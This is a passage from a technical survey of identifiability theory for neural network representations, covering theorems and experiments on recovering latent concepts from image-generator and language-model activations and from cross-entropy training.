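Z_l is the list of concepts at level l, with more abstract concepts at lower values of l. This is called a selection model because the dataset contains only arrangements of parts that form something coherent. Selection makes the parts dependent on one another, just as learning that two dice total 7 makes their numbers dependent. In a conventional hierarchy, the parts would be independent given "bicycle", and the model would need many extra arrows between them to ensure that the wheels are attached to the frame.

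These arrows run the same way as the computation in an image classifier, where later layers compute objects from the edges and textures that earlier layers detect. The functions are exact in both cases, which makes the model look well suited to networks. To describe how images arise, however, Kong and colleagues go through the levels in the other direction and draw the details at random:

Z_l ~ P(Z_l | Z_{l−1})

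The sequence starts from the caption, Z₀, and ends with the image. Their theorem assumes this process, faithfulness and four further conditions:

- At each level, the concepts and some independent exogenous variables together determine the image through a smooth map with a smooth inverse.
- Given one level, the next more detailed level has a smooth probability density.
- For a concept with n parts, and at any values of those parts, there are n + 1 values of the concept for which the gradients of log p(parts | concept) differ in n linearly independent directions.
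- For each part, there is some set of higher concepts whose only common part it is.

The last condition requires sparse links between concepts and their parts. Suppose concept A consists of parts a and b, B of b and c, and C of a and c. Then A and B share only b, A and C share only a, and B and C share only c. If a and b always contributed to the same concepts, nothing would distinguish them.

If a rival model satisfies the first two conditions, gives no concept more parts than it really has, and generates the same distribution of images, the theorem implies that its concepts match the true ones component-wise at every level. The proof starts from the captions, which play the same role as class labels in the work of Khemakhem and colleagues. Each caption variable changes the distribution of a group of concepts, which identifies the group as a block, and the overlaps between blocks isolate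 single concepts. The recovered concepts then serve as captions for the next level down. The 2023 theorem on nonlinear hierarchies recovered only blocks.

### Exact selection and the theorem's conditions

The exact functions that make the model resemble a network violate these conditions. Let Z = a + b, where a and b are continuous. If Z is 5, the pair (a, b) must lie on a line, and a distribution on a line has no density over the plane, so the second condition fails. The third condition fails because Z can only be 5 when a is 2 and b is 3, which leaves no other values to compare. Faithfulness fails, as in the die example, because Z is constant given a and b, and therefore independent of any more general concept it helps to form.

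Adding noise solves only some of these problems. If Z = a + b + e, with e independent of a and b, the density can exist. But a and b affect Z only through their sum, so changing Z changes the gradient of log p(a, b | Z) only along the direction (1, 1). The third condition fails because, with two parts, the gradient must change along two directions. It would hold if, for example, a determined the average of Z and b determined its spread.

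The theorem is self-consistent because it uses only the random, top-down description. It covers hierarchies in which neither a concept nor its parts fully determine the other, so it doesn't cover a network that computes each concept exactly from its parts.

### Experiments on image generators

Kong and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, at three stages of noise removal: timestep 899, when the image is still mostly noise, and the later timesteps 500 and 100. Each autoencoder had 5,120 entries, ten of them active at a time. Their sampler added noise between steps, so the activations at 899 do not determine those at 500.

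The stages did differ in scale. The most active entry covered 53 per cent of the picture at timestep 899, 30 per cent at 500 and 27 per cent at 100. Switching it off changed the finished picture by 0.220, 0.020 and 0.002 respectively on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference. The entries were also useful for controlling the output. Suppressing those related to nudity reduced the rate of nude images from 98.7 to 0.66 per cent on one set of adversarial prompts, the lowest rate of any method compared. On another set, the rate fell from 69.7 to 2.11 per cent, but several other methods did better.

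To find the links between levels, they ran the PC algorithm on binary lists marking the ten strongest entries for each image. Binary variables have no smooth density, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Every list also marks exactly ten entries, so the value of any one entry can be worked out from the others, which is another exact relation of the kind that misleads PC.

The order of computation also conflicts with the selection arrows. Activations at timestep 899 are computed before those at 500 and influence them, so within the generator, influence runs from general to particular. An edit at timestep 100 can't affect anything at 899. The editing experiments therefore can't test whether a face is a function of its eyes and mouth, although they show that the generator determines large features before small ones.

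Kong and colleagues define the "true latent variables" as real-world factors, such as a person's age, and contrast them with a model's learned features, so their theorem is about the concepts in the data. It could apply to Stable Diffusion if the autoencoder entries were the latent variables of another model that met the theorem's conditions and generated the same distribution of images. The experiments don't establish this, and they provide no independent way to set the sparsity, which the theorem ties to the true number of parts. In tests on pictures of pandas, ten active entries gave less overlap and better coverage than four or 100, but these measures assess usefulness rather than the true number of parts.

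### Relations between positions in a text

Song and colleagues apply a latent-cause model directly to activations. Let h_t be the activation at token t and z_t the list of concepts active there. They assume that

h_t = Az_t

z_t = B₁z_{t−1} + B₂z_{t−2} + … + Mz_t + ε_t

The matrices B describe how concepts at earlier tokens influence concepts at the current token, and M describes influences between concepts at the same token. Each component of ε_t is noise, independent of the other components and of everything earlier.

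The noise would be enough to identify much of this model. Subtracting from h_t everything that earlier activations predict leaves A(I − M)⁻¹ε_t, where I is the identity matrix. If the components of ε_t are independent and non-Gaussian, recovering them is an ordinary linear ICA problem. Solving it gives the noise terms, but separating A from M takes further assumptions.

Song and colleagues instead adapt an earlier theorem for nonlinear models. It requires a smooth density that is positive everywhere, sufficient variation over time, and links sparse enough that no concept has a neighbour linked to all of that concept's other neighbours. They conclude that a model with the fewest possible links recovers each concept up to order and scale. If linked concepts at the same token also have different causes at earlier tokens, the direction of every link is identifiable.

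The variation condition, as they write it, can't hold for the case they prove, in which influence reaches back only one token. It requires the derivatives of log p(z_{t−1}, z_t, z_{t+1} | z_{t−2}) to vary with z_{t−2} in as many independent ways as there are derivatives in the list, including those with respect to z_t. With a reach of one token, the logarithm is

log p(z_{t−1} | z_{t−2}) + log p(z_t | z_{t−1}) + log p(z_{t+1} | z_t)

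Only the first term contains z_{t−2}, and it doesn't contain z_t. The mixed derivatives with respect to z_t and z_{t−2} are therefore always zero, which leaves too few linearly independent vectors to satisfy the condition. The result might still hold under a different condition, perhaps through the ICA argument, but that argument requires independent noise.

Real activations can't provide enough independent noise. Given the preceding text, h_t depends only on which token comes next, and the Pythia models have a vocabulary of about 50,000. If k components of the noise vary independently and each takes at least two values, they have at least 2^k possible combinations. So at most 15 components can vary independently, but the models that Song and colleagues fit have between 768 and 6,144 concepts. In practice, Song and colleagues calculate ε_t as the part of the estimated z_t that other concepts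 don't predict, and penalise the sum of its absolute values. That penalty suits independent noise with a sharply peaked distribution, but a low value shows only that ε_t is small.

On artificial data with real noise, the method recovered the concepts with a mean correlation of about 0.9 in up to 1,024 dimensions. An earlier nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions.

They then trained it on 50 million tokens of activations from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, allowing influences from up to 20 tokens back. In legal text it found a link from "appeals" to "affirmed", the term for a higher court upholding a decision. They scored such links by dividing each link's coefficient by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The legal link scored 19.95, compared with 0.54 for a regression on the codes of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The scores were 8.63 against 0.94 for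 XML files and 2.66 against 0.74 for emails. Some of this advantage may come from the method's sparsity penalty on B, which pushes most coefficients towards zero and so shrinks the standard deviation.

A link from "appeals" to "affirmed" need not exist inside the network. Judgments use the words in that order, so the same relation would appear in the activations of a network that processed every token separately. To test whether attention carries information between them, a researcher would need to edit the activation at "appeals" and look for a change at "affirmed". The links in M, such as the one from a month to a full date, describe features that tend to occur together. They can't be steps of the computation, because a layer produces its whole activation at a position at once.

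### Reasoning steps as latent choices

Kong and colleagues' work on reasoning uses text, rather than activations, as the observed data. The latent variables are discrete choices of two kinds. Skills are local operations, such as substituting one expression into another, and routing mechanisms determine which earlier result the next operation uses. The variables form a hierarchy with tokens at the bottom. Each choice is the coarsest exact function of the variables below it that keeps all their information about the rest of the solution.

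The proof here depends on this exactness, which was a problem for the image theorem. If a choice has few possible values, it limits how a cue in the text can depend on the rest of the solution, which lowers the non-negative rank (a version of matrix rank for tables without negative numbers) of a table of probabilities. The proof uses these drops in rank to find which tokens belong to one choice. It then groups the token patterns that give the same predictions, and each group is one value of the choice. Because the text determines the choice exactly, one can calculate its value for every solution and treat it as data for the next level. If the choice were a noisy function of the text, one would get only probabilities for its value.

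The theorem also assumes faithfulness, but only for independences between observed variables. This avoids the simplest conflict with determinism, because nobody conditions on a latent choice. A conflict can still arise when one choice contributes to two higher ones. Suppose a choice S is an exact function of token a, one higher-level choice requires S to fit with token b, another requires S to fit with token c, and nothing else connects b and c. Given a, we know S, so b and c are independent. But d-separation treats S as unknown and leaves the path from b through S to c open, so faithfulness requires b and c to be dependent given a. The assumptions are compatible if each choice contributes to only one choice above it, but the proof is meant to cover more general graphs.

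The randomness here comes from having several solutions to the same problem. If every problem in the training data has a single model solution, the same steps always occur together and cannot be separated. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts and training favours the successful ones. This adds the missing variation, provided that the attempts differ. For example, suppose a step appears in 10 per cent of attempts, and attempts succeed half the time with it and a quarter of the time without it. The step then appears in 18 per cent of the successful attempts.

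Kong and colleagues tested this on string-manipulation tasks built from 24 functions and 10 routing patterns. They started with a model trained on worked three-step solutions, which solved 4.8 per cent of new four-step tasks. Reinforcement learning on single steps raised this to 14.8 per cent, while reinforcement learning on three-step tasks raised it to 42.6 per cent. So practising steps in combination helps a model combine them in new ways, as the theory predicts. But the experiments measure accuracy, and a model could recombine the functions correctly without representing each one as a separate variable. Determining whether it represents them separately would require examining its activations.

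### Pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts

A sparse shift autoencoder doesn't need noise in h. Joshi and colleagues assume that the final-layer activation at the last token is a linear function of the concepts in the text, h = Az, and take the difference between two texts:

h̃ − h = A(z̃ − z)

Any concept that stays the same within every pair cancels out of the differences. The total number of concepts can therefore exceed h, as long as at most h of them ever change. The autoencoder reconstructs these differences from a code whose average number of non-zero entries is limited.

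Suppose two concepts change by δ₁ and δ₂, but only one changes in any pair. The correct code has one non-zero entry per pair. A code that mixes the concepts into δ₁ + δ₂ and δ₁ − δ₂ has two, so a limit of one non-zero entry rules it out. The general theorem recovers every changing concept up to order and scale. It assumes that the columns of A for these concepts are linearly independent, that their changes span every direction, and that the limit equals the true average number of changes per pair. Each concept must also stay fixed in some pairs, and every other concept must change in at least one of those pairs. Most concepts can change in each pair, provided they aren't always the same ones.

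The sizes of the changes must also be continuous. Suppose two concepts both change in every pair, each by +1 or −1. Half the sum and half the difference of these changes then form a code with only one non-zero entry per pair, which is sparser than the true code with two. Many concepts in language, such as singular and plural, have only two values, so this condition may often fail.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, and measured how well the entries of the code correlated with known concepts. On word pairs in which two concepts were correlated but only one changed at a time, the mean correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.58 for the best ordinary sparse autoencoder and 0.77 for a linear probe trained with labels. The gains were smaller on realistic text, with correlations of 0.76 against 0.74 for truthfulness, 0.62 against 0.61 for refusal and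 0.71 against 0.63 for sycophancy. A probe trained with labels scored 0.90 for refusal and 1.00 for sycophancy, so the activations contained the information but the shift autoencoder didn't isolate it.

In these language-model experiments, the code was as long as h, whereas in the theorem its length equals the number of concepts that change. When Joshi and colleagues made the code longer than that number, its correlation with the true concepts fell substantially, but steering (adding a learned direction to h to change one concept) became more accurate. Good steering is therefore weak evidence that a method has separated the concepts. The theorem also can't show that h represents concepts linearly, because it assumes this.

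The method fails when two concepts always change together. Joshi and colleagues' position paper gives the example of sentiment and topic. Suppose that every pair contrasts a cheerful sports report with a gloomy financial one, and that the sizes of the two changes vary. The correct code then has two non-zero entries, but so does the code made of their sum and difference, so the sparsity limit can't distinguish the two codes. If the two changes always occur in the same proportion, the differences in h lie along a single direction, and the researcher can't even tell from the data that there are two concepts. More pairs of the same kind don't help; the researcher needs some pairs in which the topic changes but the sentiment doesn't, and others in which the reverse happens.

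## What training recovers when the input determines its causes

So far we have treated the activations as data, and theorems about latent causes applied to them only if they varied in the right way. Another group of theorems starts from training. Training adjusts a network to minimize its loss, a measure of prediction error, and for the most common loss we can work out what the last activation must look like at the minimum. In these theorems, h can be an exact function of the input, without noise, because the required randomness is in the labels that the network learns to predict.

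### Two networks with the same predictions

Most classifiers and language models end by multiplying the last activation h by a matrix U, the readout, which has one row u_y for each label y. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

q(y|x) = exp(u_y·h(x)) / Σ_k exp(u_k·h(x))

In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens. The sum at the bottom is the same for every label, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another. For any two labels a and b,

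log[q(a|x)/q(b|x)] = (u_a − u_b)·h(x)

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, used this equation to compare two networks. Suppose both give every label the same probability on every input. Then their log-ratios agree too:

(u_a − u_b)·h(x) = (u′_a − u′_b)·h′(x)

If each activation contains m numbers, then m of these equations are enough to calculate h(x) from h′(x), provided the differences between readout rows are linearly independent in both networks. Then h(x) = Ah′(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. This requires at least m + 1 labels, and language models have more than enough. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has 768 numbers in its last activation and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

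Roeder and colleagues checked this on four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. The models' last hidden layers were more linearly related to one another than three earlier layers were.

The proof does not involve a generator, so it applies whether or not the inputs have latent causes. It shows that two optimal networks have the same last activation up to a linear map, but that activation could summarize the input without recovering any latent causes.

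### Replacing one network with the world

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, put the generator in the place of the second network. They assume that the causes z form a point on a sphere, and that each class c has a direction v_c around which the causes of its examples cluster:

p(z|c) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z)

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped around a sphere, and a larger κ means tighter clusters. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

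p(c|z) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ_k exp(κ v_k·z)

This has the same form as the network's own prediction, with z in place of h and κv_c in place of the readout row, so the log-ratio argument applies again. If x determines z, the class directions are spread out enough, and the network has reached the lowest possible loss, then h is a linear function of z.

In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish statistical identifiability, where separate training runs agree with one another, from structural identifiability, where they agree with the true causes.

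The theorem requires the causes to cluster in the assumed way, but the labels don't have to mean anything. Reizinger and colleagues first prove the theorem for a task in which each training image is its own class and the network has to recognise altered copies of it.

The theorem was tested on artificial data with 100 classes. A linear map from h accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation in z with five causes, 97.2 per cent with ten and 82.1 per cent with 20. Raising κ from 10 to 50 with five causes lowered the figure to 65.5 per cent, although the data still met every assumption of the theorem. Some violations of the assumptions had a smaller effect. For example, the figure was still 99.6 per cent when a normal distribution replaced the von Mises–Fisher distribution.

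### The part that the readout ignores

In the sphere model, the labels depend on every cause. Zhou and Klindt drop this requirement. They assume that

p(y|z) = softmax(Wz)

for some matrix W with one row w_y per label. After subtracting the average row from every row, which doesn't change the probabilities, they call the rank of W n′. This is the number of independent directions in z that affect the label, and it can be smaller than the number of causes n. They also assume that x = g(z) with g continuous and invertible, that h has m ≥ n′ numbers, and that training has found a global minimum of the cross-entropy loss.

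Their proof starts by splitting the loss into two parts:

loss = H(y|z) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the causes are known, and no network can reduce it. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities p and the network's probabilities q, which is zero only when they match. Some network does reach zero, for example one that undoes g and then multiplies by a suitable matrix. Every network at the global minimum must therefore match the true probabilities, so the log-ratios match too:

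(u_a − u_b)·h(z) = (w_a − w_b)·z

Now split h(z) into a part inside the space spanned by the differences u_a − u_b and a part perpendicular to that space. The equations force the first part to be linear in z. They don't restrict the perpendicular part, v(z), because its product with every difference is zero. So

h(z) = Az + v(z)

where A has rank n′. The component v(z) can be any continuous function of the causes. At most it adds the same amount to every label's score, which softmax cancels.

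For example, a yes-or-no label might depend only on the first of two causes, z₁, with log-ratio z₁. If h has two numbers and u_yes − u_no = (1, 0), the first number has to be z₁, but the second could be z₂, zero, or z₁² sin z₂ without changing the loss. If u_yes − u_no = (1, 1), the two numbers only have to add up to z₁. The activation (z₁ − k, k) is then optimal for any function k of the causes, so it is possible that neither neuron is linear in either cause.

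Reizinger and colleagues also trained a network to name the shapes in dSprites, a set of simple drawings. A linear decoder then recovered each shape's horizontal position from the activations with a correlation of 0.99. The theorem doesn't predict this result, because dSprites contains every shape at every position. The label therefore doesn't depend on position, and any information about position belongs to v(z), which the theorem doesn't cover. A linear decoder applied directly to the pixels already reached 0.92.

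### Labels with errors

Suppose the dice network learns from a person who writes down the total for each photograph. If the person never makes a mistake, every probability is 0 or 1 and the log-ratios are infinite, so no network with finite weights reaches the minimum. The theorem therefore requires labels that are uncertain even when the causes are known.

Suppose instead that the person sometimes miscounts, and that the probability of writing t falls off as a bell curve around the true total s = z₁ + z₂:

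p(t|z) ∝ exp(−(t − s)²/2σ²)

When we expand the square, the s² term is the same for every t and cancels. The log-ratio of writing 8 to writing 7 is (s − 7.5)/σ², which is linear in s apart from a constant that the network can match with a bias term. An optimal network must therefore represent the total in its last activation, up to scale and shift, but it can represent the difference between the dice in any way or not at all. A network can meet this condition by counting spots or by reading each die and adding the two numbers.

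If the person writes down the product of the dice, with the same kind of error, the log-ratios are linear in z₁z₂. Training then recovers the product, which is not a linear function of the two numbers. In general, training recovers whatever function of the causes the log-ratios are linear in. That function is the causes themselves only if we assume p(y|z) = softmax(Wz).

We can even make that assumption true by definition. If no label has zero probability, let z be the list of the labels' log-probabilities given the input. The log-ratios are then linear in z, and if the layer is wide enough, the theorem implies that h is linear in these log-probabilities, plus an ignored part. This result is about prediction and would hold even if the inputs had no causes. To learn about causes from the theorem, we need independent reasons to think that the labels depend on them log-linearly.

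The proof assumes that g is invertible, but it only needs the input to determine Wz, the part of the causes that affects the label. If the network reports the total of the dice, the photograph doesn't have to reveal the direction of the lamp. Random errors in the pixels are also harmless if the total remains readable, since we can count them as extra causes with zero weight. But if one die partly hides the other, the photograph no longer determines the total, and the network can at best represent uncertainty about it. That case requires a different theory.

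### A layer that is too narrow

If h has fewer than n′ numbers, the network generally can't match the true probabilities. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoder, the map from z to h, is then nonlinear for all but special choices of W.

To see why, suppose that the best encoder were linear, h = Az. Because A has too few rows, z can move in some direction without changing h, even though the true label probabilities change. Where Az = 0, the network predicts every label with equal probability. Zhou and Klindt show that this could be optimal only if all the readout rows were identical. The network would then predict equal probabilities for every input, and another linear encoder would do better, which contradicts the assumption that this one was best. A nonlinear encoder can instead choose the best h for each z separately.

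An experiment tested this by training encoders with between 2 and 10 outputs, using n′ = 8 and 64 labels. Some encoders were linear and others were small neural networks. With 2, 4 or 6 outputs, the neural networks matched the true probabilities better than the linear encoders did. With 8 or 10, both kinds matched them almost perfectly. The difference nearly disappeared at 8 outputs for three different distributions of z. This confirms that a linear encoder is good enough once it has enough outputs. The experiment doesn't test whether a network can invert a generator, because the encoders received z itself as input.

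The theorem doesn't rule out superposition of strictly sparse causes. Its proof assumes that z can vary freely in every direction around some point, and z never does this if only a few causes are ever active at once.

### Labels that come before the causes

Even when a layer is wide enough, the matrix A can mix all the causes that matter for the label. Removing the mixing takes further assumptions, and Zhou and Klindt propose different ones depending on whether labels cause latents or latents cause labels. For example, someone who writes a digit by hand decides on the digit first, so the label causes the shapes of the strokes. When someone labels a photograph, the contents of the scene cause the label. The main theorem uses only p(y|z), so it covers both cases, and recovering z doesn't show which one produced the data.

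When labels come first, Zhou and Klindt assume that each cause is a non-negative number with an exponential distribution, so that small values are common and large ones rare. The rate λᵢ(y) of cause i depends on the label. Given the label, the causes are independent:

p(z|y) = Π λᵢ(y) exp(−λᵢ(y)zᵢ)

If labels are equally common and the product of the rates is the same for all of them, Bayes' rule gives the log-linear form. The layer must have exactly as many neurons as there are causes, which leaves no room for v(z). Three further assumptions are that activations can't be negative, that their total variance within a class is fixed, and that training selects the network with the smallest average squared activation among all those with the lowest loss (an energy limit). Under these assumptions, every neuron's activation is a positive multiple of exactly one cause.

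The following example shows why mixing increases energy. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent exponential variables with mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron equal to z₁ has an average squared activation of 1² + 1 = 2. A neuron equal to (z₁ + z₂)/√2 also has variance 1, but its mean is √2, so its average squared activation is 2 + 1 = 3. The difference (z₁ − z₂)/√2 has mean 0 and a lower average square of 1, but the theorem excludes it because it is sometimes negative.

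The test of this theorem did include a generator, a fixed nonlinear network that scrambled five causes. The trained encoders recovered the causes almost perfectly up to a linear map. Single neurons came to match single causes more slowly and less reliably. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, only three of ten runs reached an average correlation of 0.90 between neurons and causes within a million training steps. With a weight decay of 0.03, all ten runs did.

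Zhou and Klindt then broke the assumptions one at a time, starting from a correlation of 0.994. Allowing negative activations had little effect, and even a purely linear output layer reached 0.968. Allowing negative causes, by randomly flipping the sign of each cause, reduced the correlation to 0.770 when the probability of a flip was 10 per cent and to 0.049 when it was 50 per cent. So non-negative activations are sufficient in the theorem but not necessary in practice, at least in this small setting with weight decay, while non-negative causes seem essential.

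### Sparse causes behind the labels

When causes come first, the label may depend on them only through a compressed measurement A\*z, where A\* has n′ rows and n columns. Zhou and Klindt show that the matrix A in the trained network then maps exactly the same directions to zero as A\* does. If two sets of causes have the same measurement, the network represents them identically, apart from v(z).

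The measurement can still determine every cause if at most k causes are non-zero at a time and the spark of A\*, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, is greater than 2k. If two different cause vectors, each with at most k non-zero entries, gave the same measurement, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries and A\* would map it to zero. At most 2k columns of A\* would then be linearly dependent, which the spark condition rules out.

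For example, suppose there are three causes and two measurements, and the columns of A\* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any two columns are linearly independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3, and the causes can be recovered when only one is active. The measurement (2, 2) must then come from z₃ = 2. If two causes could be active, it could also come from z₁ = z₂ = 2.

The condition also requires every cause to affect the label. A cause with no effect has a column of zeros, which is linearly dependent on its own, so the spark is 1. In the dice network, the lamp's column is all zeros, and the two dice have identical columns. The dice aren't sparse either, since each always shows a number.

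When the condition holds, the layer can represent more causes than it has dimensions, as in superposition. But here the compression comes from the labels, not from a lack of dimensions, and widening the layer would only leave more room for v(z).

In the experiment, 16 causes affected the labels through eight measurements, and one, two or three causes were active at a time. Zhou and Klindt compared three ways of recovering the causes from the activations:

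| Method | What it uses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary least squares | Known causes for 5,000 training examples | Explains about half the variation |
| Lasso | The matrix A, and a preference for few active causes | Recovers the causes almost perfectly |
| Dictionary learning | Only the activations | Correlation of about 0.86 with one active cause, and notably lower with more |

Least squares levels off at about n′/n, here 8/16, because a linear decoder can use only 8 of the 16 directions. Lasso does better because it searches for a sparse solution. Both relied on information that researchers don't have for real networks, where neither A nor the causes are known.

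Dictionary learning is the closest to what a sparse autoencoder does, and it was imperfect even with a single active cause. Under the theorem, the sparse solution is unique once A is known, but a sparse autoencoder must also learn A, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. The theorem also applies only after v(z) is removed from the activation, whereas an ordinary autoencoder is trained to reconstruct all of h. This difficulty didn't arise in the experiment, because a layer with eight numbers and eight measurements has no room for v(z). As in the capacity test, there was no generator to invert, and the encoder was linear by design.

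Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap between their theory and real data is whether truly sparse causes exist, and they suggest that no amount of data or theory may settle that question. The explanation of why sparse autoencoders might work depends on sparsity, though the main theorem doesn't.

### Close to the minimum

Real training never reaches the exact minimum of the loss. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network with nearly the lowest loss need not be nearly linear in the causes.

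A simple version of the construction has a layer with two numbers and four labels. In one network, the readout rows for the labels point north, east, south and west, and the activation for each input points in the same direction as the row for its label. A second network swaps the north and east rows, along with the activations for those two labels, but leaves south and west alone. No linear map turns one set of activations into the other, since a linear map that swaps north and east must also swap south and west. But if the readout rows are long, both networks give the right label a probability close to 1, and their predictions are almost identical. The predictions differ mainly in which wrong label gets the smallest probability.

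The log-ratio proof relies on those small probabilities. Lowering a probability from one in a million to one in a billion changes a log-ratio by 6.9 but barely affects the loss. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if every input has only one correct label, two networks can both come as close as we like to zero loss without being close to linearly related. They also found image classifiers with similar accuracy but dissimilar activations, apparently for this reason. The same problem may have contributed to the drop to 65.5 per cent in the sphere experiment, since tight clusters make the labels almost certain, though Reizinger and colleagues attribute such drops to samples crowding around the class directions.

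Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, ask how much closeness would be enough. If the scores themselves are close, and not just the probabilities, then the activations must be nearly linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees close scores only if every label has a probability of at least some τ. The bound is

(distance between scores)² ≤ (4 log²τ/τ) × KL

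With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.01 would then guarantee, at best, that the squared distance is below about 234,000, which is useless in practice.

These results show what could happen, but networks may still end up close to linearly related for other reasons. Roeder and colleagues found that separately trained image networks became more linearly similar as the amount of data and the size of the network increased. Nelson and colleagues compared two 160-million-parameter Pythia models that were trained separately. The best linear map between them left an average error of 13 per cent of the diameter of the set of activations.

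### Earlier layers

All the log-ratio proofs concern the layer that the readout multiplies. They don't constrain earlier layers, because a network can apply an invertible function at one layer and undo it at the next without changing its output. They also don't determine how the network computes its last activation.

Nelson and colleagues obtain a result for earlier layers by limiting how much the rest of the network can distort distances. If two networks produce the same outputs, and the map from some earlier layer to the output stretches or shrinks small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, then the activations at that layer agree up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The agreement is exact when L is zero, but the error grows quickly, and √(2L + L²) is already 0.14 when L is 0.01.

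This limit excludes the φ trick unless φ nearly preserves distances. It also excludes networks that discard information after the layer in question. If the output depends only on z₁ but an earlier layer also represents z₂, then changing z₂ changes that layer's activation but not the output, so the later layers shrink the distance between the two activations to zero. An ordinary ReLU also shrinks the distances between negative values to zero, because it maps them all to zero. The result therefore fits autoencoders, which have to reproduce their input, better than classifiers, which discard most of it.

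Even if networks agree at an earlier layer, they may not have found the causes. To show that they have, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the network reconstructs its input perfectly, that the causes are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the generator nearly preserves distances. Their example of the last assumption is a white square moving sideways across a black picture. A small shift changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so equal changes in its position produce equal changes in the image. They applied linear ICA to the activations of ordinary autoencoders trained on four image datasets with known causes, and it separated the causes about as well as methods designed for the purpose.

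## What a network represents when the causes remain uncertain

Most theorems about training do not cover inputs that leave the causes uncertain, such as a photograph of two dice in which one partly hides the other. If the picture fits a 5 and a 6 equally well, no function of it can always equal the number on the hidden die. The best a network can compute is a summary of the posterior p(z|x), the probabilities of the causes given the input.

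### A noisy measurement

Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x = z + noise, where the noise has a standard normal distribution. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of +1 against −1 are

log[p(z = +1|x)/p(z = −1|x)] = [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²]/2 = 2x

At x = 0.5 the log-odds are 1, or a probability of about 0.73. The best possible guess at z is the sign of x, and it is wrong 16 per cent of the time no matter how large the network is.

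Although the cause takes only two values, the log-odds can be any real number. This feature is an exact function of x, so it varies with the noise in x. The function also depends on the variance of the noise and on how common each cause is. When the causes are equally common and the noise has variance σ², the log-odds are 2x/σ², so with a variance of 0.25 the same x = 0.5 gives log-odds of 4 and a probability of 0.98. If +1 were nine times as common as −1, the log-odds would rise by log 9, or about 2.2, for every x.

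An activation equal to 2x carries as much information about z as any network could extract from x. A researcher who checked whether it recovers z up to scale would find a correlation of only 0.71, but this should not count as partial failure.

### Log-posteriors of concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, apply this idea to language models. They treat human-interpretable concepts, such as tense or topic, as discrete latent causes z that produce both a context x and the next token y. The concepts can influence one another in any way, but once we know them, the context carries no further information about the next token. So

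p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|z)p(z|x)

Their theorem is that the last activation is approximately

h(x) ≈ A[log p(z = zᵢ|x)]ᵢ + b

where the list has one entry for each combination of concept values. Five yes-or-no concepts have 32 combinations.

The logarithms come from the softmax. Suppose that the next token in the noisy example names z. The log-ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is then 2x, and an optimal network's last activation must contain it, by the argument that Roeder and colleagues used to compare two networks. The formula is exact here even though x leaves z uncertain, because the next token removes the uncertainty. The question in the 2025 paper is therefore how much uncertainty about the concepts remains given both the context and the next token.

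Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, replace the combinations with a separate log-posterior for each concept:

h(x) ≈ A[log p(z₁|x); …; log p(z_ℓ|x)] + b

Five yes-or-no concepts now need ten entries instead of 32. If the formula holds, a linear map might isolate one concept. With the 2025 formula, a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that contain the concept, and a linear map can't do this to logarithms. The new theorem has three conditions:

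- Diversity: as Roeder and colleagues also assume, there are enough tokens whose readout rows differ in independent directions.
- Informational sufficiency: the entropy H(z|x), which measures the uncertainty about the concepts given the context alone, approaches zero.
- Regularity: any two of these tokens imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts. As H(z|x) approaches zero, the total variation distance between p(z|y) for the two tokens must shrink faster than 1/|log(1 − e^(−H(z|x)))|.

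### Uncertainty that has to vanish

The second condition excludes posteriors that leave the cause uncertain, such as the one at x = 0.5 in the noisy example, where the entropy is 0.84 bits out of a possible 1. When the entropy is close to zero, one value of z has nearly all the probability, so knowing the posterior is almost the same as knowing the cause. The 2025 theorem allowed for graded beliefs to some extent, but the 2026 theorem drops that allowance in order to treat concepts separately.

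The proof relies on low entropy to replace the joint posterior with a product of separate ones. Low entropy makes this replacement accurate on average, but the formula contains logarithms, which can be far off for unlikely combinations. Suppose two concepts are both present with probability 0.01 and otherwise both absent. The true log-probability that both are present is log 0.01, or −4.6, while the product of the separate posteriors gives 2 log 0.01, or −9.2. As this probability falls towards zero, the entropy does too, but the gap between the two logarithms grows. Liu and colleagues state in their proof that the approximation is accurate for the high-probability combinations. If the concepts were independent given the context, the replacement would be exact at any level of uncertainty.

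The regularity condition causes another difficulty. Suppose the next token names z correctly nine times out of ten instead of always. The posterior and the next-token prediction then come apart:

| x | Log-odds of z given x | Log-odds of the next token given x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.18 |

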